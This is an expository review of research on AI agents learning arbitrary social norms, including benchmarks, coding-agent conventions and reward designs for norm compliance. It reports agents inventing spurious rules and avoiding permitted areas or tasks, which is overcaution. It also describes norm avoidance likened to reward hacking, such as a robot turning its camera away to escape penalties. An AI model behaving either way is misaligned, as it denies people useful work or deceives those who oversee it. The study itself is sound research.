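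Direct edit was the most reliable design, with an average of 0.61. Infer then edit reached 0.63 with Gemma 4 31B but only 0.12 with GPT-5 Nano and 0.06 with Qwen3 8B, probably because a mistake in the summary carries over into every later edit. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests agents in text games with strange hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The paper similarly reports that agents can learn better from raw records of past play than from summaries of it. An agent that keeps the original record can go back to it when a conclusion turns out to be wrong.

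The more elaborate designs also included instructions that conflicted with some of the rules. The contrastive module's editing step must produce plain text with "no special characters", although about a third of the 48 rules require a symbol or an emoji. With Qwen3 8B, this module never followed the rule to include a star emoji. The instruction probably doesn't fully explain this failure, because the same module and model scored 0.79 on a rule that required a star symbol. The theory of mind module includes an instruction to ignore differences in length, which makes it hard for the model to discover that replies must stay under 30 words. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not suit such rules.

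They also tried to improve the theory of mind module on six of the rules, using Qwen3 8B. The basic version followed the rule 20.0% of the time. Having the model also infer what the established agents thought of the newcomer raised this to 21.1%, and having it state its confidence raised it to 20.9%. Both additions together gave 20.5%. With one run per rule, differences this small could easily be chance, so the results don't suggest that more reasoning about other minds would solve the problem.

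### Rules mixed with quirks

In the central experiment, the established agents also have quirks. Suppose the rule is to include a smiley. One agent might also write everything in lowercase while the other uses exclamation marks everywhere. The established agents don't exclude a newcomer for leaving out either quirk. Wynn and colleagues measured over-imitation as the share of interactions in which the newcomer copied at least one quirk.

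Combinations of module and model that followed the rule more often also tended to copy more quirks. A more accurate description of the rule did not prevent this. In one run, the rule was to include a lightning-bolt emoji. The theory of mind module identified this rule, but its description also required a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish", all of which were quirks. It even gave each element a function, with the lightning bolt marking paragraphs, the star marking secondary points in lists, and the two words serving as tags. In another run, the rule required a star, but the contrastive module's inferred rule required "velmish" in every reply.

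Copying the quirks along with the rule is the same mistake the machine makes when it learns to hum from the arrow-maker. But in this experiment copying the quirks carried no penalty, and it was safe. If a newcomer has noticed four odd features and does not know which one is the rule, a reply with all four will be accepted, while leaving one out at random carries a one-in-four risk of exclusion. The inequality for copying steps of unknown purpose implies that an agent should copy everything when copying carries no penalty.

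The direct edit module had even less reason to be selective. Its instructions told it to match the patterns in the conversations and did not mention a rule, so it was doing as instructed when it copied a quirk. The other modules were asked for a rule, so their mistakes are better evidence that they failed to infer one.

The setting also makes it harder to tell rules from quirks than in most human groups. With only two established agents, one agent's quirk appears in about half of the replies the newcomer reads, compared with a tenth in a group of ten. The theory of mind module is supposed to consider each agent separately, but it receives their replies pooled, without the speakers' names. If half of the replies contain a star, the module cannot distinguish one agent always using it from both using it sometimes.

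When the newcomer gets "No response.", it learns that something was wrong with its reply, but not what. It could still find the rule by experiment. With four candidate features, it could leave out two and see whether it got a response, which would show which pair contained the rule. Leaving out one feature of that pair would then identify the rule. The newcomer had up to 150 rounds to try this, but none of the modules plans such trials. They form a guess and edit the next reply to fit it, so a guess that includes the rule and three quirks keeps succeeding, and nothing prompts the model to drop the quirks.

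### A limit of 200 words

Wynn and colleagues next capped the newcomer's replies at 200 words, so that copying long quirks would leave less room for its answer. They told both the newcomer and its module about the cap, and gave the established agents long-winded quirks, such as beginning with a Shakespearean sonnet, writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet, or setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. The sonnet alone would take over a hundred words. A newcomer that could tell which features were quirks should leave them out.

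Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply for nearly all modules and models. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest module model, lost over half of both its task performance and its rule-following with every module. Wynn and colleagues conclude that what first looked like learning a norm was indiscriminate imitation. They contrast this with children, who copy fewer useless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

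The result fits that conclusion, but other causes could have contributed. The experiment introduced the cap and the new quirks together, and either alone could have hurt performance. The cap makes editing harder even for a module that ignores every quirk, because the module has to add a rule to an existing reply, keep the reasoning and the answer intact, and stay under 200 words. The long quirks, such as sonnets and alphabets, fill the conversations the module learns from, which makes the one small feature that matters harder to spot. Testing the cap without the long quirks, and the long quirks without the cap, would show how much each contributes.

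The abstract's conclusion is even broader, that current AI systems are good at mimicry but cannot discern "socially enforced order". The experiments support only the narrower claim that these models, with these modules, did not separate an enforced rule from the quirks around it. The newcomer had about four billion parameters and the largest module model had 31 billion, both small by the standards of late 2026. No people took the same test, so it is unknown how many quirks, such as the stars and sonnets, a human newcomer would copy from two strangers who answered either fully or not at all.

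### Learning whose word counts

Community size mattered in an earlier experiment with a norm module. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) placed an agent based on GPT-4 as a newcomer in a simulated farming village called Skymeadow. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announced which fruit everyone should harvest. The other villagers followed fixed scripts and criticised anyone who picked the wrong fruit. The agent had to work out whether the villagers obeyed any chieftain and, if there were several, which one.

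Before the newcomer acted, its module predicted whether the villagers and each chieftain would criticise the action. Using the weighted majority algorithm, the module gave every chieftain a weight and lowered it whenever that chieftain's verdict did not match the villagers'. If each mismatch halved a chieftain's weight, five mismatches would leave it at 1/32 of its starting value.

In the first experiment, the villagers ignored the only chieftain. With one villager to learn from, the newcomer still sometimes picked the chieftain's apples. With five, it almost stopped, whereas an agent without the module kept picking many apples despite the criticism. In the second experiment, the villagers all obeyed one of several chieftains. The agent with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the agent without it often failed to settle on that fruit.

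This was an easier problem than the one in the debates. The chieftains stated the candidate rules aloud, so the newcomer only had to choose between them, and the villagers had no quirks. The critics also named the offence, for example by complaining that a neighbour had ignored a particular chieftain, which is far more informative than "No response."

### Stronger models among hidden rules

NormGym, which appeared a month after the debate experiments, tests more capable models. Li and colleagues wrote 50 arbitrary rules for simulated places such as a café or a bank. The rules cover forbidden zones, queue shapes, when an agent may move and who may use which door. A newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule. The researchers then arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the rule, so the newcomer cannot pass by luck.

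Claude Opus 5 finished 55.3% of errands without a breach, well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (44.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.0%). Four smaller models scored between 0% and 3.3%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule in advance, it reached 90.7%, so its main difficulty was learning the rule. The best human performance averaged 88.0%, but this figure counts only the best of about four attempts at each rule. If every participant had a 50% chance of a perfect result, the best of four would be perfect 94% of the time. The human figure therefore shows that people can solve the tasks, but it is a poor estimate of how an average person would do.

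One experiment in NormGym tested the claim that models cannot separate rules from other regularities. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra, unenforced habit, such as pausing after every move or leaving by the same door. The model's results stayed perfect for six of the eight rules, and it never mistook the habit for the rule. Its performance fell on the other two, which both forbade the use of a particular door. In one of those cases, it took the pauses to be part of a system of queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

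This distinction is harder than the one in the debates, because a habit that everyone shares looks more like a norm than one agent's quirk does. But the model had better evidence, since every breach in NormGym receives a visible mark. The test included only rules that the model had already mastered, so it shows that an irrelevant habit rarely makes the model fail on those rules, but not how the habit would affect rules that the model finds difficult.

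The models stated some rules that did not exist. Li and colleagues split each model's final written belief into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Of the rules that Claude Opus 5 stated, 43% were spurious and 29% only repeated its general instructions. In one case, Claude Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid that nobody enforced. GPT-5.6 Sol stated fewer rules, of which 34% were at least partly correct.

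So the model that finished the most errands without a breach also inferred many rules that did not exist. The reason may be the same as in the debates. Avoiding a permitted area adds a few steps to a path, while a single breach loses twice as many points as reaching a goal earns. A robot in a real care home that avoided half the rooms for a similar reason would be less useful to the residents.

Training has helped only a little so far. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. Its success rate rose most, from 0% to 13.7%, when it practised both choosing permitted actions and judging whether another agent's proposed action would break the rule. The trained model still learned almost nothing from watching others, which matters when a newcomer should not have to break a rule to discover it.

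### Mockery in a group chat

The sanctions in these experiments are uniform signals, such as a red mark or a refusal. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested six models as newcomers to simulated group chats, where disapproval took more varied forms. The three or four other participants, played by a language model, followed a hidden norm and reacted when the newcomer broke it. For example, a group discussing exam results might expect members to answer bad news with a dark joke and find sympathy awkward.

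Claude Opus 4.7 backed down, by apologising or changing its tone, after 84.3% of sanctions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 79.7%. The four open-weight models ranged from 57.6% to 71.9%. Across the models, the rate was 80.4% after a direct rebuke but only 61.4% after mocking parody, so a model like these might have missed some of the villagers' laughter at the long arrows. A model that is merely polite would also score well on this measure, even if it hadn't learned the rule.

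Jacniacki and Bilski also examined whether the models learned from watching. The more examples of the norm Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen before their first breach, the fewer breaches they made afterwards (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The other four models showed no clear relationship. The correlation could also arise without learning, because a model whose usual style happens to suit a group will make its first breach later and fewer breaches after it. But that would not explain why only the two strongest models showed the pattern, so some of it is probably learning.

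The models' usual style strongly affected how often they followed a group's norms. The tests used pairs of opposite norms, so no single style could satisfy both. The models complied 99.3% of the time when group members addressed each other informally, but only 64.3% when members used formal address. They also complied more often in groups that liked long answers (91.3%) than in groups that liked short ones (81.7%). Anyone who tested only one norm from each pair could therefore mistake a model's default style for an ability to learn local norms.

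### Conventions in software projects

Coding agents, which are language models that edit and test software, already work in communities with arbitrary conventions. For example, a program can return a task's identifier as the number 1 or as the text "1". Either works, but a project usually settles on one, and reviewers may reject code that uses the other.

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol, six choices of this kind while they added a function to a small program for managing tasks and projects. Without any examples to follow, all four preferred the same option in each pair. When the existing code consistently used the other option, they switched to it in 359 of 360 trials. This is not surprising, since their instructions told them to follow the existing code's conventions, but it does show that strong models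 can easily set aside their own defaults for an arbitrary convention.

The agents' choice depended on which files contained the examples. The new function dealt with tasks. When three files about tasks used one option and three files about projects used the other, the agents followed the task files 96% of the time. This is sensible if conventions differ between parts of a program. But in some trials the choice also depended on which task file contained an example. With the number of examples held constant, moving them from one file to another could raise the share of trials in which an agent followed them from 0% to 100%. In one setting, a single example in the right file had more influence than two in other files. One programmer's quirk could therefore spread if it was in the file that the agent consults. Zhu and colleagues observe that existing code records what earlier developers chose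 but rarely why, so the agent cannot tell from the file whether anyone would defend the choice.

People can spare the agent this guesswork by writing the rule down. When all the existing code used the unwanted option, a written rule led to working code with the desired option in 59 of 60 trials. A code example did so in 38 of 60, and no guidance in none of 60. Many projects already write their rules down. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. It found at least one rule in 98.2% of projects' instructions and rules about code conventions or quality in 74.4%.

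Written rules help only if the agent finds them and knows where they apply. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) presents a test of whether agents follow projects' policies, and gives an example of a change that passed every functional test but violated the contribution guidelines. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from Jinja, a tool for generating web pages. An agent's change passed all 171 checks but lacked the changelog entry that Jinja's guide requires.

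The RepoNorm system collects a project's rules before the agent starts work. It extracts some from documents and infers others from the code, then looks for counterexamples. In Jinja, for instance, several functions that reduce a list to one value return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. A model might propose this as a rule for all such functions, but the function that adds up a list returns zero, and the one that joins pieces of text returns empty text. RepoNorm therefore narrows the rule to functions that select one item from the list, and checks it again. The debate modules either lacked this search for exceptions or performed it badly.

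On 121 programming tasks with three models, RepoNorm increased compliance with project rules by 7% to 11% relative to agents without it. For requirements about how to contribute, such as those for the list of changes, the increase was 32% to 45%. Of a sample of the rules it collected, 86% were correct.

Counterexamples in code can show that a pattern is too narrow or too local to be a general rule, but a pattern without exceptions may still be only a shared habit. To tell whether it is more than that, a coding agent would have to learn from reviews in which maintainers reject a change and say what was wrong with it. RepoNorm relies instead on a project's files and the history of its code.

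## Combining a learned convention with a task reward

A coding agent may know that a project requires a changelog entry and still leave it out if its reward depends only on whether the code works. Once an agent has learned a rule, its designers still have to decide how much task reward it should give up to follow that rule.

Suppose a delivery robot in an office building has learned two rules. It should give way to wheelchair users in narrow corridors, which takes 20 seconds, and stop to greet the receptionist, which takes 5 seconds. Giving way is important because a wheelchair user would otherwise have to brake or back up. The greeting is a silly rule because the receptionist loses nothing material if the robot skips it.

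### A weighted sum

The simplest method adds a term for the rule to the task reward:

R = R_task + λR_norm.

R_norm could be −1 for each violation and 0 otherwise, so that λ is the penalty for one violation in units of task reward. If each second of delay lowers the task reward by 0.3, giving way for 20 seconds lowers it by 6, so the robot gives way only if λ is above 6.

The designers have to choose λ, which is hard when R_norm comes from a learned model whose scores have no natural unit. When rule and task conflict, the robot breaks the rule if doing so gains more task reward than it loses in norm penalty. This is sensible for a greeting, but a large enough task reward would justify any violation. The sign of R_norm also matters. If the robot earned 2 units for each greeting instead of losing 2 for each omission, it would gain a net 0.5 per greeting and might keep greeting the same receptionist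 all day.

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, generate rewards from norms automatically. A designer writes each norm, such as "a buyer must pay with cash", as a formal statement. A program then checks whether the robot's behaviour fulfils the norm, violates it or does neither, and sets the reward accordingly. Because the statements refer to roles such as "buyer", the same norms can apply in different shops.

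### A limit on violations

Designers can instead set a limit κ and have the agent earn as much task reward as it can within it:

maximise E[total R_task], subject to E[number of violations] ≤ κ.

The designers no longer have to choose the penalty for a violation, because the training program can find λ itself. It raises λ while the robot breaks the rule more often than κ allows, and lowers it otherwise. Doubling every task reward would not change the robot's behaviour, whereas with a weighted sum the designers would have to double λ too to keep the behaviour the same.

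An agent with a single limit on total violations will break whichever rule saves it the most time. Suppose the robot meets both the wheelchair user and the receptionist on every delivery, and the limit κ is one violation per delivery. It will greet the receptionist and cut off the wheelchair user every time, because cutting off the wheelchair user saves 20 seconds and skipping the greeting saves only 5. It will do this even when nobody is in a hurry, since every second saved adds to its reward. Separate limits for the two rules would prevent this.

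A limit on the average number of violations also permits rare disasters. A robot limited to an average of one violation per hundred deliveries could commit a hundred in one delivery out of ten thousand, as long as it committed none in the others. Sometimes no policy can meet the limit. If a corridor is so narrow that the robot must occasionally block someone, the robot can't use a limit of zero to decide what to do.

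### A strict order

A third method ranks the objectives, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this by elimination. Starting from the set Π₀ of all policies, the agent takes the objectives in order of importance and keeps only the policies that come close to the best remaining one:

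Πᵢ₊₁ = { π in Πᵢ : max Jᵢ − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ }.

Here Jᵢ(π) is the expected total of reward *i* under policy π, the maximum is over the policies still in Πᵢ, and εᵢ is the allowed slack. If avoiding violations comes first and the slack is zero, the robot never breaks a rule to save time. With a slack of 0.1, it may commit 0.1 more violations on average than the most compliant policy would. Some policy always satisfies this condition, whereas a fixed limit may be impossible to meet.

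The designers have to specify the order and the slacks, but not an exchange rate between rule and task. The drawback is that the agent can pursue the task only as far as the rule allows. If every route carries a small risk of breaking a rule, the best option for a robot with no slack is to stay at its charging station. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier methods of this kind sometimes failed to reach the goal. Those methods also lacked theoretical guarantees, because the Bellman equation, which calculates an action's value from the value of what follows it, does not apply to them.

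Ranking rules strictly above the task is especially risky when an agent has inferred the rules and may have got them wrong. A robot that saw a 1% chance that a corridor was off limits would take a detour of any length to avoid it. An agent that ranked rules this way and inferred as many spurious ones as the models in NormGym did would get little done. A weighted sum handles doubt better, because the robot can multiply the penalty by the probability that the rule exists.

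It seems better to combine the methods than to rank every objective in a strict order. Designers could use a strict order or a tight limit for rules that protect people, and a weight for silly rules such as the greeting. If they instead ranked important rules first, the task second and silly rules last, the robot would never greet anyone, because a greeting always takes time and an objective ranked below the task only decides between plans that do the task equally well.

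None of the three methods stops an agent from changing its situation so that a rule no longer applies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. People also avoid norms this way. Some Ik, for example, hunted in secret to avoid sharing. A robot that used the goods lift to avoid the receptionist would do little harm. But if the penalty depended on what the robot's own camera recorded, the robot might learn to point the camera away from wheelchair users.

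### Treating all rules alike

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system may treat every rule it sees people enforce as equally important. This works well in ordinary circumstances. But when following all the rules becomes very burdensome, they expect the system to "economize equally across the rules", when it would do better to keep the important rules and compromise on the silly ones.

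Suppose the delivery robot loses 5 units of reward for breaking any rule and 0.3 for each second of delay. Greeting the receptionist takes 5 seconds, which loses it 1.5 units, less than the penalty, so it greets her. Giving way to the wheelchair user takes 20 seconds, which loses it 6 units, more than the penalty, so it cuts the user off. If the penalties are instead 50 for cutting off a wheelchair user and 2 for omitting the greeting, the robot follows both rules. If the loss for delay then rises to 0.5 per second, giving way loses it 10 units and greeting 2.5, so it drops only the greeting.

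| Loss per second of delay | Penalty of 5 for either violation | Penalty of 50 for either violation | Penalties of 50 (wheelchair) and 2 (greeting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Follows both rules | Follows both rules | Follows both rules |
| 0.3 | Greets but cuts off the wheelchair | Follows both rules | Follows both rules |
| 0.5 | Greets but cuts off the wheelchair | Follows both rules | Gives way but skips the greeting |
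| 3 | Breaks both rules | Greets but cuts off the wheelchair | Breaks both rules |

If both penalties are raised to 50, the robot still makes the same error, but only when the delivery is more urgent. With equal penalties, it first drops whichever rule takes longest to follow, regardless of how much that rule matters. This is worse than cutting back equally on both rules, because all the time saved comes from cutting off the wheelchair user. The last row shows that even with well-chosen weights, the robot will do this if the delivery is urgent enough. If cutting off a wheelchair user is never acceptable, the rule against it needs a limit of zero violations or priority over the task.

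The robot may not be able to learn which penalties to use from watching sanctions alone. People might scold someone for skipping a greeting as often as for blocking a wheelchair, and in the legibility model, the same people punish both kinds of violation. The robot also has to estimate the harm to the person affected, which requires knowing how being blocked affects a wheelchair user.

The penalties also determine how sure the robot should be before it follows a rule. At 0.3 per second, it should give way if it thinks there is more than a 12% chance that the rule exists (6/50), but it should greet only if it is more than 75% sure (1.5/2).

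### Steering with a children's comic

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system that steers a task policy with a separately learned judgement of what is normal. The judgement came from a text classifier that earlier work had trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant behaves properly. Because the classifier was already trained, nobody had to demonstrate good behaviour for each new task. Given a sentence describing an action, it returns one score for normal behaviour, L₊, and one for abnormal behaviour, L₋.

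The researchers compared three ways of using these scores:

- GG-pos multiplies the task reward for each action by L₊.
- GG-mix multiplies it by L₊ − L₋, so an action that the classifier condemns can turn a gain into a loss.
- GG-shaped leaves the reward alone. It multiplies the task policy's score for each available action by L₊ − L₋ just before the agent chooses, a technique called policy shaping.

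The experiments tested the agents in three small text-based worlds. In Playground World, a player gets ready for a match and can help or annoy teammates on the way. In Superhero World, the quickest way to stop a bank robbery includes beating an informant and shooting the robbers, but a longer, peaceful way also works. In Clerk World, a post office clerk earns reward by stamping forms, but each time the clerk helps someone, one form loses its reward.

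An agent given only the task reward took the violent shortcut in Superhero World, while GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful route. But in Clerk World, GG-pos and GG-mix helped almost nobody. GG-shaped helped far more often, but got about 40% of the highest task score.

Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the reward for normal behaviour was too small to make up for the lost forms. Their formulas suggest a simpler reason. They multiply the task reward by the judgement, and helping someone earns no task reward, so the result is zero whatever the judgement. This cannot fully explain the result, though, because in Playground World GG-pos learned to spend about 40% of its counted actions on optional good behaviour.

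The classifier was the weakest part of the system. Fifty online workers wrote the descriptions of the actions, which yielded three sets of phrases. With one of these sets, GG-mix took both peaceful and violent actions in Superhero World. Averaged over the descriptions, the classifier rated shooting the robbers as more normal than abnormal (0.324 against 0.289) and walking south as more abnormal than normal (0.365 against 0.279). Its scores also measure its confidence that a description sounds wrong, not how much harm the action does, so an agent guided by them may avoid a clearly described rude act more strongly than a vaguely described assault.

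### Later systems

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) provides a larger test, with 25 text adventure games that reward agents for solving puzzles. Every action also has a moral label, so researchers can score progress and conduct separately. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, extends the idea to 134 games and labels particular wrongs such as deception, theft and killing.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, use MACHIAVELLI to steer agents that have already finished training. They train a separate classifier for each kind of wrong and mix its preferences with those of the task policy:

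π(a) = (1 − α)P_task(a) + αP_norm(a).

The designer can change α at any time without retraining the agent. But mixing cannot rule out an action that the task policy would sometimes choose unless α is 1. If the task policy would choose a harmful action 90% of the time, an agent with an α of 0.5 will still choose it at least 45% of the time.

The table gives average results for ten games. Mujtaba and colleagues compared their method with an older one, a version of the weighted sum that subtracts a penalty during training from the value of any action a classifier labels harmful.

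| Agent | Share of available points | Violations (random agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 29.7% | 162 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7% | 106 |
| Mixed policy, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 |
| Classifier alone, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 |
| Random choice | 12.0% | 100 |

The mixed policy earned just over half as many points as the agent with a training penalty, yet it committed only slightly fewer violations. This comparison is a little unfair to the mixed policy, because its results are averaged over agents that each tried to avoid only one kind of violation. The mixed agents steered by the killing classifier killed much less, with a killing score of 50, compared with 162 for the task-reward agent and 102 for the agent with a training penalty.

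Mujtaba and colleagues average the classifiers with equal weights when they steer against several wrongs at once, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. They also found that agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to killing. An agent that weighted all wrongs equally would treat one lie as no better than one killing.

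Other systems keep the norms explicit. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) makes compliance a separate objective and uses a theorem prover to derive violations from written norms that allow exceptions. The Pinocchio thesis adds advisers that argue over whether a norm applies in the current situation. Both approaches let people check why the agent counted something as a violation, but someone first has to write the norms down or extract them.

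*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations of different norms into a policy that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no objective could be improved without worsening another. This excludes wasteful policies but does not determine which norm should take priority. For example, a robot that always gives way but never greets people could be Pareto-optimal, and so could one that does the reverse.

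A system can also learn the task and the norm as a single reward. Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot on a small set of human demonstrations until it learned to wait when someone was coming through a narrow doorway. The robot learned a map that assigns each position a reward based on both the way to the goal and the custom of waiting. Designers don't have to choose λ with this method, but they also can't adjust it later, for example when the robot has an urgent delivery.

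### Norms in a crossing game

In some tasks, following a norm also helps the agent reach its goal. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026), 96 people played a game in which one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car on crossing paths. Players could change only their speed. Each started with 50 points, lost some for every change of speed, and gained 50 for crossing first. A collision wiped out both scores and added a penalty of 100 for the car and 150 for the pedestrian.

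The researchers compared successful and failed crossings among 3,456 games and identified three principles:

- Outcome predictability: it becomes clear early on who will cross first.
- Value alignment: one player insists while the other yields. The researchers express each player's attitude as an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and in good crossings the two angles add up to about 90°.
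- Advantage awareness: the player who is closer or faster goes first, and when neither has an advantage, the car usually does.

Yang and colleagues then had five language models take over from human players at 6,924 moments in the recorded games. Without guidance, three of the models raised the predicted collision risk but were no more likely to cross first. Telling the models to avoid risk reduced collisions but made them too cautious. When their instructions included the three principles, all five kept the risk at or below the human level, and four were at least as likely as people to cross first.

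The language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate the choices of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had 24 new participants play against these networks. When the network imitated the model given the three principles, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as when it imitated the unguided model. The score was also 43% higher than when two people played each other, but only 12% higher than with the version told to avoid risk. In games between programs, networks that imitated human players did not do as well as the one based on the three principles. The network trained only on the best human crossings did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because its training data had no examples of players recovering from a bad start.

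In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues used a weighted sum. They trained one agent on the task alone and another with extra terms in its reward:

0.010 × ΔW/100 − 0.010 × max(0, E − 5.27) − 0.020 × |S − 90|/90.

ΔW is the change in the two players' expected combined score, E measures how uncertain the outcome has been so far, and S is the sum of the two angles. The predicted risk of a collision settled at about 5% for the agent with these extra terms and 15% for the agent without them. In games between programs, the agent with the extra terms earned the most points for itself and for the pair.

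The researchers say that this comparison isolates the effect of the norms, but they also raised the weight on avoiding collisions from 0.015 to 0.030 and lowered the weight on moving forward, so some of the added safety may come from these changes. The formula also has no term for advantage awareness.

Nobody in the game sanctioned anyone, so the three principles describe good coordination rather than social norms in the sense used so far. Collisions already lose points, so the extra terms help an agent find behaviour that its task reward favours anyway. The delivery robot's greeting is a harder case because it takes time and does nothing for the delivery.

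### Separate scores for the task and the norm

A single score can rise because an agent behaves worse. Suppose a delivery is worth 20 units and breaking either rule carries a penalty of 5. A robot that follows both rules scores 20 − 6 − 1.5 = 12.5. If it greets the receptionist but cuts off the wheelchair user, it scores 20 − 5 − 1.5 = 13.5. An owner who sees only the total couldn't tell this 1-unit gain from the gain the robot would make by following both rules on a route about three seconds shorter.

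The test *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, June 2026) avoids this by scoring the task and the norm separately. Its 550 simulated scenes cover eleven everyday tasks, such as crossing a road, collecting a parcel where others are queuing, or looking for a friend's ball in his house. The agent sees the scene from its own viewpoint and receives a goal that does not mention the norm. It can always reach the goal with or without violating the norm. One program checks whether it reached the goal, and another checks whether it followed the norm along the way.

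Without guidance, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They did both in 20.3%. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they reached the goal by breaking the norm. A test that scored only the goal would have counted these trials as successes.

The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
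|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

General norms made little difference to compliance, but a description that never mentioned a rule tripled it. The model had apparently learned the norms but did not detect that one applied to the scene. The description also made the model less likely to reach its goal, and it failed the task in a quarter of the trials in which it followed the norm.

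Across all three models, 6.8% of trials without guidance failed because the model broke the norm to reach the goal or gave up the goal to follow the norm. That share rose to 21.9% when the models knew the exact rule. These figures are approximate, because a language model classified the failures and a human checker agreed with it on 81% of a sample.

Compliance can also rise because an agent does less. In one task, a lost traveller has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the agent both followed the rule and completed the task fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of all trials, the agent followed the rule without completing the task. Averaging a goal score and a norm score would not reveal this either. If both scores are 50%, the agent may have met both requirements in half of the trials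 or in none.

An overall compliance rate still treats all rules alike. A robot that greets everyone but cuts off wheelchair users scores the same as one that gives way but never greets. Zhao and colleagues therefore also report each task separately. When the models had the exact rule, they followed it in 63.8% of trials overall. They were polite to a person standing in their way in 97.0% of trials, but used the crosswalk in only 38.7%.

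## When an agent has reason not to follow an arbitrary rule

A robot that obeyed every rule it had learned would get a perfect compliance score even if some of those rules were unfair, out of date or irrelevant to machines. People may also follow a convention they wish they could drop, and a machine that follows it too can make dropping it harder.

### Unfair rules

The way norms arise does not make them fair. Leibo and colleagues point out that some persist only because of habit or because they suit people in power. Even a silly rule can burden the people who have to follow it.

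Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, imagine a company that asks its staff how its robots should behave. People tend to hear male voices as more authoritative, so the staff might choose a male voice for robots that give orders and a female voice for robots that do communal tasks. The choice is arbitrary, but it would reinforce the idea that men make better leaders, which the same staff say they reject. In another example, a receptionist robot asks visitors to uncover their faces, as many western European workplaces expect. Coggins and Steinert say this would offend Muslim women who wear a hijab. A hijab leaves the face visible, so the example fits a face veil better, but it does show how designers from one background can overlook the people a rule burdens.

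A machine may judge fairness badly. An outsider, for example, might pity the Awá for the hours they spend smoking arrows, though the work is part of being an Awá man. Asking people does not always solve this problem. Coggins and Steinert warn that a panel of experts may impose its own idea of what is good for everyone, and that a vote lets 51% of users overrule the other 49%. People also hide their views. Researchers found that many students disliked heavy drinking but joined in because they wrongly thought their friends approved of it. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. A robot that watched these students, or asked them in front of each other, would learn a norm that many of them privately disliked.

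These doubts matter less when the robot restrains only itself. If it takes a longer route around a temple floor, only its owner loses anything, but a visitor who has to uncover her face may lose a good deal. An agent therefore needs better evidence that a rule is fair before applying it to other people than before following it itself.

### Rules that people have dropped

Some norms disappear within weeks. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic many Europeans stopped shaking hands, and a robot that still offered its hand would have seemed inept or even dangerous.

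A machine can also learn an abandoned norm from old text. Coggins and Steinert worry about steering agents with a model trained on children's stories, because even stories from ten years ago may contain ideas about parenting that have since gone out of fashion. The classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant* carries this risk. Leibo and colleagues similarly argue that a language model trained only on text from 1950 would learn very different norms about gender and authority than one trained on text from 2025. If people followed a custom for 40 years, dropped it two years ago, and wrote about it equally often every year, about 95% of the text would still describe them following it.

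A few articles explaining why people gave up a custom may influence a model more than many that merely mention it, so the proportion of old text does not determine what the model will do. Models can also drop old habits in response to current evidence, as coding agents did when they gave up their preferred options to match existing code. But Leibo and colleagues expect norms absorbed in training to be harder to change than rules a model reads in its instructions. A social custom may also leave less consistent evidence than a software project.

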